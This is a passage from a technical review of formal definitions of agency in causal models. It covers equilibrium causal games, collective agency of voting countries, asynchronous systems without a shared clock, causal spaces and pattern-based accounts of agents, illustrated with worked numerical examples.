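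To see why, let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of state 1 after actions 0 and 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. An accurate critic predicts

Q(0) = r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀
Q(1) = r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁,

and the actor chooses the action with the higher prediction. For example, let s₀ = 0.2 and s₁ = 0.9:

| r₀ | r₁ | Q(0) | Q(1) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1 |
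| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0 |

A single agent that maximized the reward would make the same choice for all values of s and r. Leaving out the critic therefore gives a strong abstraction in which the remaining decision is a best response to the reward. Such an agent does have an incentive to influence the state.

This result depends on the critic predicting both actions correctly, which its utility doesn't require. Suppose the critic in the first row predicts 0.22 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. The actor always chooses action 0, and that prediction is right, so the critic has no reason to change. Both are making best responses, but they get a reward 22% of the time instead of the possible 64%. The paper excludes this outcome by choosing a function for the critic that is accurate about untried actions. If it had used a relation that allowed every best response, the pair would have had extra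 equilibria and the abstraction would have failed. In practice, learning algorithms need some exploration to justify the assumption.

The coarse model also cannot represent interventions on the critic. If an engineer replaced the critic with one that always predicted a higher reward for action 0, the actor would choose action 0 regardless of the actual reward.

### Countries that vote

The paper's experiment asks whether one can treat a country as an agent when its citizens decide by vote. Each country chooses a level of pollution q. A citizen's utility is

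aq − bq² − dQ²,

where Q is the world total and a, b and d vary from person to person. The coarse model gives each country a utility of the same form, with parameters A, B and D. In equilibrium, country c then pollutes

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q, where α_c = A_c/B_c and δ_c = D_c/B_c.

The simulation had 1,000 citizens in five countries, with populations ranging from 99 to 412. Interventions reduced the citizens' taste for pollution, a, by up to 0.1 from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65, as taxes or advocacy might. A neural network was trained on 1,000 such interventions to map the citizens' new preferences to a value of α for each country, and the coarse model then predicted pollution for 500 new interventions. For two of the three voting systems, a separate regression estimated δ from each country's response to changes abroad.

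These are the average errors, summed over the countries. With average preferences, total pollution is about 8.3. The baseline always predicts the pre-intervention pollution.

| Voting system | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

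In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country then maximizes the sum of their utilities. This sum has the same form as the country's utility in the coarse model, so the abstraction is exact. The remaining error comes only from the network. With the median vote, the abstraction is not guaranteed to be exact, so the low error is more informative.

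Under the third system, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. A model with fixed preferences for each country can't predict a random choice, which explains why the baseline also does badly. The formal definition compares distributions, not single draws, so the high error doesn't prove that these countries aren't agents.

I don't think the low errors are strong evidence of agency either. For given values of δ, any combination of pollution levels is an equilibrium for some α, namely α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q). The network receives the preferences of all 1,000 citizens and can assign any α to each country, so it could fit any predictable voting system, whether or not the countries acted like agents. A harder test would be to let each country's α depend only on its own citizens' preferences, then force one country's pollution to an unusual level and check how the others respond.

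### Equilibrium causal games and the choice of equilibrium

Dadgostari and Nazemi define an equilibrium causal game by nine components: the players, their possible actions, their payoffs, an equilibrium concept, what each player knows, the noise distribution, a selection rule, what the analyst observes, and any further constraints, such as conservation laws. Each player's equilibrium condition becomes a structural equation, so the game gives a cyclic SCM.

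In the earlier examples, the forced quantity was an intervention on an action, and the subsidy was an intervention on a payoff. An intervention can also change the set of players. If a third firm enters the market, where the price is 12 minus total output, all three firms produce 3 and the price falls from 4 to 3. If one of the original two firms leaves instead, the other produces 6 at a price of 6. In the couple's game, replacing a custom of going to the opera with a custom of going to football changes the selection rule.

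The effect of changing a payoff can depend on the selection rule. Suppose the first partner's payoff from going to the opera together rises from 2 to 3. If the rule selects the equilibrium in which both choose opera, their choices don't change. If it selects the equilibrium in which both randomize, the second partner's probability of choosing opera falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because 1/4 is now the probability that makes the first partner indifferent between the two options. The first partner's probability of choosing opera stays at 2/3.

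The papers treat such games differently:

| Framework | What it does with several equilibria |
|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | keep every equilibrium that the rationality relations allow, and ask what holds in all of them or in some |
| *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* | keeps every solution of the mechanism functions, which already include a way to break ties |
| Dadgostari and Nazemi | keep one equilibrium, which the selection rule determines |

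Dadgostari and Nazemi prove little about the selection rule. The rule matters only when there are several equilibria, and their theorem on predicting the results of interventions excludes changes to the rule.

Whether a group is a collective agent can also depend on the selection rule. The pair with a shared payoff of 1 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1) acts like a single agent if the rule always selects the better equilibrium. If the selected equilibrium depends on history, a pair that starts at (0, 0) stays there even though both members would prefer (1, 1). The members' goals and best responses are the same in both cases, so the coordination comes entirely from the selection rule. Anyone who assumes such a rule should explain what in the system implements it, such as communication or a common program.

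### Equilibria that best responses don't reach

Dadgostari and Nazemi give a contraction condition that makes a selection rule unnecessary. It is like the one that Saha and colleagues use, but it applies to the players' best responses within each loop of the causal graph. In a linear game with interaction matrix B, a spectral radius of B below 1 is sufficient.

A game can have a single equilibrium without meeting this condition. In their example, a small electricity market, the determinant of I − B is 1 + 2c and the spectral radius is √(2c), where c measures how strongly demand responds to price. The determinant is never zero for positive c, so there is always exactly one equilibrium. But when c is above 1/2, repeated best responses move away from it.

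The following equations have these two properties. Two households with solar panels each buy q = 3 − cp units of electricity, where p is the price, and the price equals their total demand. With c = 1, the equilibrium is a price of 2 and a demand of 1 each. If the price starts at 3 and the households and the market respond in turn, the price goes through

3, 0, 6, −6, 18, …

and its distance from 2 doubles each time, as with the heater at gain 2 that reads the temperature once per step. For small changes, Dadgostari and Nazemi show that one can still calculate how a selected equilibrium moves, provided that the linearized equations have a unique solution there. They call such an equilibrium valid even if the iteration diverges.

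Repeated best responses also diverge in their simulation of five competing electricity producers, where the equilibrium is unique but the spectral radius is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. In a simpler market with five identical firms and a price of 12 minus total output, each firm produces 2 in equilibrium. If all five produce 3 and then repeatedly respond simultaneously, each firm's output drops to 0 and then alternates between 6 and 0. For the simulated producers, the model predicts that a carbon tax of $30 per ton would cut emissions by 22.2%. This prediction requires no data on past cost changes, whereas a statistical model fitted only to changes in demand misses the shift from dirtier to cleaner producers. The prediction assumes that the producers reach the new equilibrium by some process other than simultaneous best responses.

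### What equilibrium data leave open

In the simulation, the analyst knows the structure of the game. Dadgostari and Nazemi also ask whether an observer could learn the structure by watching the equilibrium. Suppose two quantities X and Y influence each other linearly, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, all of these models produce exactly the same data:

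| Change in Y if someone raises X by 1 | Change in X if someone raises Y by 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 |

All four are also stable under repeated updating. In the last model, raising X lowers Y, even though the two tend to be high together. In one of the paper's three-variable examples, two stable models fit the same data but give effects of 0.218 and −1.352 for the same intervention. Noise that isn't normally distributed can remove this ambiguity, because the shape of its distribution provides information that correlations don't.

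The problem is worse if the observer sees the variables only through unknown sensors. Suppose that

V₁ = 0.5V₂ + U₁
V₂ = 0.5V₁ + U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are independent noise, and that the sensors show V₁ − 0.5V₂ and V₂ − 0.5V₁. The readings are then just U₁ and U₂. A system whose parts don't interact at all, with one sensor for each part, would give the same readings. In general, for a sensor matrix H, the readings depend on the interactions only through the product H(I − B)⁻¹, so a different H can compensate for any change in B. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that if there are two or more variables without self-effects, and both the wiring and the sensors are unknown, every stable pattern of interactions fits the passive data equally well. This holds for any distribution of the noise.

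Adding a known amount to V₁'s equation doesn't distinguish the two systems either, because it changes both systems' readings in the same way. An experimenter can tell them apart by replacing a variable's mechanism. If the experimenter cuts V₁ off from V₂ and sets V₁ to a random value W, the first sensor shows 0.75W − 0.5U₂ in the interacting system and W in the other one.

To recover all the interactions among d variables, the experimenter has to replace the mechanism of every variable, or of all but one if the remaining variable directly affects all the others. The experimenter also has to calibrate the sensors with changes of known size. In a simulation with four variables, the error in the estimated interactions was 1.24 with no mechanisms replaced, 0.71 with three and 0.04 with all four. The estimator used in that simulation needs all four to be replaced. Knowing which variables directly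 affect which others can reduce the number of experiments. For example, if the experimenter knows that three variables form a one-way ring, replacing one mechanism is enough.

Known interactions can rule out some kinds of game. In a potential game with linear responses, if one player's action affects another's, the reverse effect must exist and have the same sign. For three players who all affect each other, the product of the effects around the loop must also be the same in both directions. The heater and the room fail this test because more heating raises the room's temperature, while a higher temperature reduces the heating. Two weights joined by springs pass it, so passing does not show that the parts have goals.

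Equilibrium data have a more basic limitation for detecting agents. The definition in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* concerns how a mechanism responds in every context, but an observer of a settled system sees only the contexts that occur at equilibrium. Suppose firm 1 doesn't maximize anything and always produces a/3, where a is the number in the price formula. Firm 2's best response is also a/3, so the equilibrium is the same as if both firms maximized profit. The data can't distinguish the two cases, even if demand changes often and the observer sees every quantity without error. But if a is 12 and a regulator makes firm 2 produce 6 every day, a profit-maximizing firm 1 will cut its output from 4 to 3, while a rule-following firm 1 will keep producing 4.

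## Systems with no shared clock

Whether players reach a game's equilibrium often depends on the order in which they move, although the equilibrium itself does not. Many systems have no shared clock to set that order. Computers on a network, firms in a market and cells in a body each act at their own pace. A definition of an agent for such systems can use only the order that the events themselves provide.

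### An order made of messages

The "happened before" relation from *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* follows the sequence of events inside each process and the messages between processes. Take the heating controllers of three houses:

| Controller | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | p1: reads its thermometer | p2: sends the reading to Q | p3: turns its heater down |
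| Q | q1: reads its thermometer | q2: receives P's message | q3: sends a message to R |
| R | r1: reads its thermometer | r2: receives Q's message | r3: turns its heater down |

The chain p1, p2, q2, q3, r2, r3 shows that P's reading happened before R turned its heater down, although P never contacted R. No chain connects p3 and r3 in either direction, so neither can have affected the other. Lamport calls such events concurrent, but they need not be simultaneous. For example, r1 is concurrent with both p1 and p2, even though p1 happened before p2.

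The controllers can still number their events. Each controller counts its own events, and when it receives a message, it moves its counter past the number on the message. If every counter starts at 1, r1 gets the number 1 and q3 gets 4. If R's counter starts at 10, r1 gets 10 and comes after q3. Both numberings put the sending of every message before its receipt, so a single time index is available, but part of its order, such as whether r1 comes before q3, is arbitrary.

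The partial order also depends on which events the model includes. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who enters another request on another computer. The computers may order the second request before the first, because the model doesn't include the phone call.

The processes in a network can even follow an agreed, artificial sequence of steps. Suppose P and Q each keep a copy of a dial that stands at 18. P's command adds 3 and Q's command sets the dial to 20, so the result is 20 in one order and 23 in the other. In Lamport's algorithm, every process numbers its commands, breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the processes, and carries out a command only when it has received every earlier command. Every copy of the dial then goes through the same states. A network without a shared clock can therefore run the standard agent loop, using each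 command's position in the agreed order as the step number.

The drawback is that one stopped process halts all the others, and without physical time a crash is indistinguishable from a pause. An experimenter waiting to see whether a system adapts has the same problem, because if there is no limit on delays, the lack of a response doesn't prove that none will come.

### What a causal graph needs

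An acyclic causal graph needs only a partial order. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) notes that one can solve the equations of a finite acyclic model in any order consistent with the dependencies. A model of the three houses has a variable for each event's outcome. Each variable has an arrow from the previous event in the same process, and a message's receipt also has an arrow from its sending. Changing P's reading can then affect r3 but not q1. If the receiver ignores the message, one can leave out the arrow from its sending.

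Definitions stated on graphs therefore still apply. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test uses decisions, utilities and their mechanisms, none of which has to be assigned a time. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is defined using a decision's direct causes. A Markov decision process, by contrast, requires the state of the whole environment at step t, and the messages don't determine what R was doing when P reached p3. Flint's definition of an optimizing system has the same problem because it describes movement through configurations of the whole system. The test that compares agents with devices can still be used on a single process, whose inputs and outputs form a sequence.

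Some calculations require more ordering than the definitions do. Suppose P and Q belong to one agent, whose goal is to have exactly one of their two heaters on, and they decide without hearing from each other. MacDermott and colleagues' first algorithm starts with the last decision and works backward, but here neither decision is last. The best rule for P depends on Q's rule, and the best rule for Q depends on P's, so the decision rules form a cycle even though the events do not.

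### Four firms, two schedules

The two competing firms from earlier examples settle at 4 each, whether they revise their quantities together or in turn. Now let there be four firms, each with the best response

q = (12 − the others' total)/2.

The only equilibrium is 2.4 each. If all four start at zero, the quantities develop as follows:

| Round | All revise together: each firm | Firms revise in turn: firms 1 to 4 |
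|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 |
| 2 | −3 | 3.38, 3.19, 2.34, 1.55 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.46, 2.82, 2.58, 2.07 |
| 4 | −9.75 | 2.26, 2.54, 2.56, 2.31 |

When the firms revise simultaneously, the difference from 2.4 changes sign and grows by half each round, but when they take turns, they converge. As with the heater at gain 2, the equations alone don't determine whether they converge.

If output can't fall below zero, the four firms alternate between 6 and 0, like the five identical firms earlier. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that with a linear price and constant unit costs, simultaneous best responses always lead to an equilibrium or a two-round cycle.

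Turn-taking works here because the game, like the one with two firms, has a potential, which never falls when a firm revises alone:

φ = 12 × (sum of the quantities) − (sum of their squares) − (sum of the products of all pairs).

In the first round of turn-taking, φ rises from 0 to 36, 45, 47.25 and then 47.81, toward a maximum of 57.6. When all four firms jump to 6 together, φ falls from 0 to −72, because each firm responded to values that its rivals were about to change. By Flint's definition, the firms are an optimizing system for φ when they take turns but not when they move together. A model that replaces the firms with a single agent maximizing φ describes the equilibrium correctly in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

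People seem less sensitive to the schedule. In *Stability of the Cournot Process* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2002), 48 participants played a similar game in groups of four for 40 rounds. In half of the groups, everyone could revise in every round, so exact best responses should swing between extremes. In the other groups, each player had a one-in-three chance per round of having to keep the old quantity, which is enough to make best responses converge. Average total output over the last 35 rounds hardly differed, at 82.8 and 84.3 respectively, and was close to the equilibrium of 79.2.

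The participants moved all the way to their best response only about 5% of the time. Their choices looked like a mixture of best responses and imitation of the others' average. Huck and colleagues calculate that such a mixture converges even when all players revise at once, if best responses have less than 80% of the weight. So in this game, the schedule matters more when the players optimize more exactly.

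### Convergence under every schedule

In 1969 Daniel Chazan and Willard Miranker, two researchers at IBM, found a condition under which a linear system reaches its solution whatever the schedule. Write the equations as x = Bx + c, as before. Any variable may update at any moment, using outdated values of the others, with three restrictions:

- No update uses a value from the future.
- Every variable keeps updating forever.
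- Every old value eventually drops out of use.

The process converges from every starting point under all such schedules if

ρ(|B|) < 1,

where |B| is the matrix B with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and ρ is the spectral radius. Wolfson-Pou and Chow (2024), in *Asynchronous Semi-Iterative Methods and the Asynchronous Chebyshev Method with Multigrid Preconditioning*, add that if ρ(|B|) is above 1, at least one schedule fails. Simultaneous updating needs only ρ(B) < 1. The difference is that positive and negative influences can cancel when they arrive together, but may reinforce each other when they arrive at different times.

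For the two firms, ρ(|B|) is 0.5, so they converge however they time their moves. For four firms it is 1.5, which fails the test. The correctly wired heater passes at gain 0.5, where ρ(|B|) is 0.71, and fails at gain 2, where it is 1.41.

Turn-taking isn't always the safer schedule. These three equations have only one solution, in which all the variables are zero:

x = 2z − 2y
y = −x − z
z = −2x − 2y

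Starting from (1, 1, 1), the two schedules give:

| Round | All update together | Update in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −2, −4) | (0, −1, 2) |
| 2 | (−4, 4, 4) | (6, −8, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (24, −28, 8) |

Simultaneous updating finds the solution in three rounds, while updating in turn keeps moving further from it. The four firms are different because they affect each other symmetrically. Wolfson-Pou and Chow note in *Convergence Models and Surprising Results for the Asynchronous Jacobi Method* that updating in turn always works for symmetric positive definite systems, while simultaneous updating often fails. The firms' equations form a system of this kind.

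*Asynchronous iterations in ultrametric spaces* (2017) gives an exact condition that also covers non-linear rules, for processes that reach their fixed point in finite time. A series of ever smaller boxes must surround the fixed point, and updating from anywhere in one box must lead into the next. A box gives each variable its own range, so any mixture of old and new values from a box is still inside it.

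Asynchronous computation can also be robust. Wolfson-Pou and Chow solved 90,000 equations with 20 parallel threads, and the asynchronous version usually reached a given accuracy sooner than the synchronous one. When one thread stopped for a while, progress slowed or reversed, but the error could fall quickly once the thread resumed. This is the recovery from disturbance that Flint's definition requires, and it happened without a shared clock. Wolfson-Pou and Chow caution that very little can be learned from existing theory about how likely convergence is in practice, since that depends on the hardware and the delays. A modeller who wants to know where the system ends up can ignore the schedule if ρ(|B|) is below 1, but has to include one in the model if it's above 1.

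### Continuous time without steps

Lamport's events are discrete, but in continuous time there is a third moment between any two. Peters and Halpern show why this is a problem for structural equations. Let X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃ and so on forever, where each variable is 0 or 1. The graph has no cycle, but the equations have two solutions, all zeros and all ones. Acyclicity guarantees a unique solution only if every chain of causes has a beginning. A model with a variable for the room's temperature at every instant also has chains with no beginning. The modeller could cut time into small steps, but would then have to choose their length and check that the results don't depend on it.

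Peters and Halpern's generalized structural-equations models replace equations with a function F that takes a context (the values of the outside variables) and an intervention, and returns a set of outcomes. In every outcome, the variables intervened on must have the values the intervention sets. The modeller also lists which interventions are allowed. For a system of differential equations, the outcomes are the paths that solve it.

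In the room that warms gradually, the heater has gain 2 and the temperature is steady at 15 degrees. If someone switches the heater off for one unit of time, the temperature falls to 8.7, then recovers to 14.7 one unit after the heater comes back on. An equilibrium SCM leaves out this recovery, while the generalized model can include it for every starting point and every disturbance. The generalized model could therefore express Flint's definition in full. But it does so by giving each variable a time, so it still relies on a clock, even though it no longer needs discrete time steps.

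These models can express exactly what causal constraints models can, and they have no graph from which to read independences. Peters and Halpern apply to them an existing definition of actual causation, which is whether one particular event caused another. The definition still works because it refers only to interventions and their outcomes. The adaptation test could work for the same reason, if the modeller includes the mechanisms as variables and specifies what happens under every setting the test uses. Peters and Halpern don't apply the test or define an agent.

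### Causal spaces

Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, start from probability theory instead of equations. A causal space has a set of outcomes with several coordinates, an ordinary probability distribution P, and a causal kernel K_S for every set S of coordinates. K_S(ω, A) is the probability of event A when someone sets the coordinates in S to the values they have in ω. There are two axioms:

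1. With no intervention, the kernel gives the ordinary distribution: K_∅(ω, A) = P(A).
2. After an intervention on S, the coordinates in S have the values that the intervention gave them.

The intervention table from the start is the model, so there are no equations to solve and cycles need no special treatment. There may be infinitely many coordinates, including one for each instant. For the heated room without noise, P puts all the probability on a temperature of 10 and an output of 5. The kernel for H gives a temperature of 13 when the output is set to 8, and the kernel for T gives an output of 8 when the temperature is set to 4.

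The axioms are too weak to rule out strange systems. They allow a system in which fixing the output at 5, its usual value, raises the temperature to 30, which Halpern's composition axiom forbids. A kernel must also return a probability distribution in every case, so an equilibrium model of the runaway cooler would have to include a distribution over resting temperatures even though the cooler has no resting temperature.

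One could look for an agent in a causal space by including decision rules and other mechanisms among the coordinates. Kenton and colleagues' search then amounts to comparing kernels for interventions that set every coordinate but one. The modeller has to decide which coordinates are decision rules, as with mechanised SCMs. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) adds maps from detailed spaces to coarser ones, which a definition of collective agency would need. Both papers are about causation in general and do not define agency.

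### Processes in which nobody comes first

The physicists Ämin Baumeler and Stefan Wolf study a more radical possibility, in which events have no causal order. In *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points* (2015), several parties each receive an input and return an output, using any function. The environment is a function w from all the outputs to all the inputs. The only requirement is that exactly one assignment of inputs and outputs is consistent, whatever functions the parties choose. *Trading causal order for locality* (2022) describes such processes as generalizations of shared states, communication channels and circuits.

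With one party, an environment meets the requirement exactly when the party's input doesn't depend on its output. If the input equals the output, a party that inverts its input leaves no solution, and one that copies its input leaves two, as in the simplest cyclic models. *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025) calls the first case the grandfather antinomy and the second the bootstrap antinomy, after the paradoxes of time travel.

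With two parties and one-bit messages, influence can run in one direction at most. If each party's input depended on the other's output, the parties could choose functions that turn the whole loop into an inversion. Three parties have more freedom. Call their outputs a, b and c:

- A receives 1 if b = 0 and c = 1, and otherwise 0.
- B receives 1 if c = 0 and a = 1, and otherwise 0.
- C receives 1 if a = 0 and b = 1, and otherwise 0.

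Each of the three parties can choose among four functions from one bit to one bit, and each of the 64 combinations has exactly one consistent result. If everyone copies, all the outputs are 0, and if everyone inverts, they are all 1. Every party's input depends on the others' outputs, so none can come first.

A party's function from input to output is in effect a decision rule, so the requirement guarantees a definite result for every combination of rules. The cyclic models with on/off heaters lacked this guarantee. Once the rules of B and C are fixed, they act as part of A's environment, and the requirement then implies that A's input can't depend on its output. For example, if B copies its input and C inverts its input, A receives 1 whatever it does. Each party can therefore treat its observation as settled before it acts, even though no order covers all three.

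One could therefore add a utility function and calculate the expected utility of each rule, or maximum entropy goal-directedness, for one party at a time. This would still exclude a heater that reads the temperature it is causing at the same instant, since that loop has only one party. The framework also assumes that parties can choose freely, which a definition of agency would have to explain. Logical consistency alone doesn't show that any such three-party process exists in nature.

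### Agents as patterns of events

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, assumes no agents at the start and asks what makes some regions of a universe agents if the same laws hold everywhere. In Biehl's view, a fixed set of variables can't in general represent an agent. A glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, moves across the grid while the cells stay where they are. The glider may also appear in some histories and not in others. Biehl therefore looks for agents among spatiotemporal patterns, meaning particular values of particular variables at particular times.

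Most patterns are arbitrary collections, so Biehl proposes a test for those that belong together. Divide a pattern x into parts x₁, …, x_k and calculate

log [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(x_k)) ].

A division of a pattern into parts has a positive value if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. The pattern's complete local integration is the lowest value over all possible divisions, and the pattern counts as an entity if this lowest value is positive.

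Suppose two fair coins land and then lie untouched. The pattern "the first coin shows heads at steps 1 and 2" has probability 1/2, and so does each of its two parts, so its integration is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. The pattern "both coins show heads at step 1" has probability 1/4, which equals the product of its parts' probabilities, so its integration is zero. A coin that stays as it is therefore counts as one entity, but the two coins together don't.

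The formula uses only joint probabilities, and Biehl develops it for Bayesian networks in general, so it applies to a system like the three houses. Biehl's definitions of action and perception are harder to transfer because they assume a Markov chain, where the whole system advances in steps. Roughly, an entity acts at a given step if a different entity could have occurred in the same surroundings and continued differently. Its perceptions are the differences in its surroundings that lead to different continuations of an entity with the same past. Both definitions compare the surroundings at one step with the entity at the next. Applying them to a system without a shared clock would first require deciding which concurrent events make up an entity's surroundings.

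The definition of action is also very broad. The coin that shows heads acts merely by continuing to show heads, because in the same surroundings a coin that showed tails would have continued to show tails. It perceives nothing, since its surroundings never affect it. Biehl regards agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and gives a soap bubble as an example of an entity that isn't an agent. The thesis explicitly leaves goals undefined, so its account can identify candidates but can't determine which of them are agents.

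Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way "geared towards successive interaction". They don't require it to have goals. "Successive" requires an order only among the agent's own interactions, which every process in Lamport's sense has. But they accept that a system of four electrons could qualify as an agent, and that whether a system qualifies depends on whether one describes it as having parts.

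### Does agency need its own time?

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that a theory of agency has to include time, at least for physical systems. They start from the idea that an organism has to keep rebuilding the parts that keep it going. A catalyst in a cell speeds up certain reactions, decays, and has to be replaced through other reactions, which depend on further catalysts. A diagram of these dependencies is circular and doesn't show time, but the parts act and wear out at different rates. The cycle continues only if each replacement arrives before the old part fails.

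They distinguish four conditions that other accounts often run together:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | the system regenerates the constraints that make its own processes possible |
| Goal-directedness | it tends to maintain the conditions for its survival |
| Agency | it adjusts its dealings with its environment in anticipation of what may happen |
| Open-endedness | it can change the variables and norms that define its future survival |

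A thermostat fails the first condition, since its designers and users supply its target and its repairs. López-Díaz and Gershenson say much the same of today's conventional machines, though they allow that an artificial system could qualify if it regenerated its own organization. This gives a reason to deny that the heated room has a goal of its own, whereas equilibrium equations give none. But the definition is demanding, since it also excludes a program that plans well and pursues its task flexibly but relies on people for electricity and spare parts.

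They call for local time, in which each process has its own characteristic lag between its inputs and its output, not a "global synchronous update rule". They use these lags to construct an asynchronous dynamic Bayesian network, in which each variable depends on others at different delays. They present the network as one possible probabilistic model of the organization, since the circular diagram alone doesn't determine the model.

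They also concede that their argument doesn't show that all formal self-reference is temporal. The reflective oracle, for instance, gives consistent answers about programs that consult it, and those answers needn't arise in sequence. Their argument for time depends on wear and repair, so it applies to organisms and self-maintaining machines. It gives no reason to require a clock in a definition that concerns only how decisions depend on their consequences.
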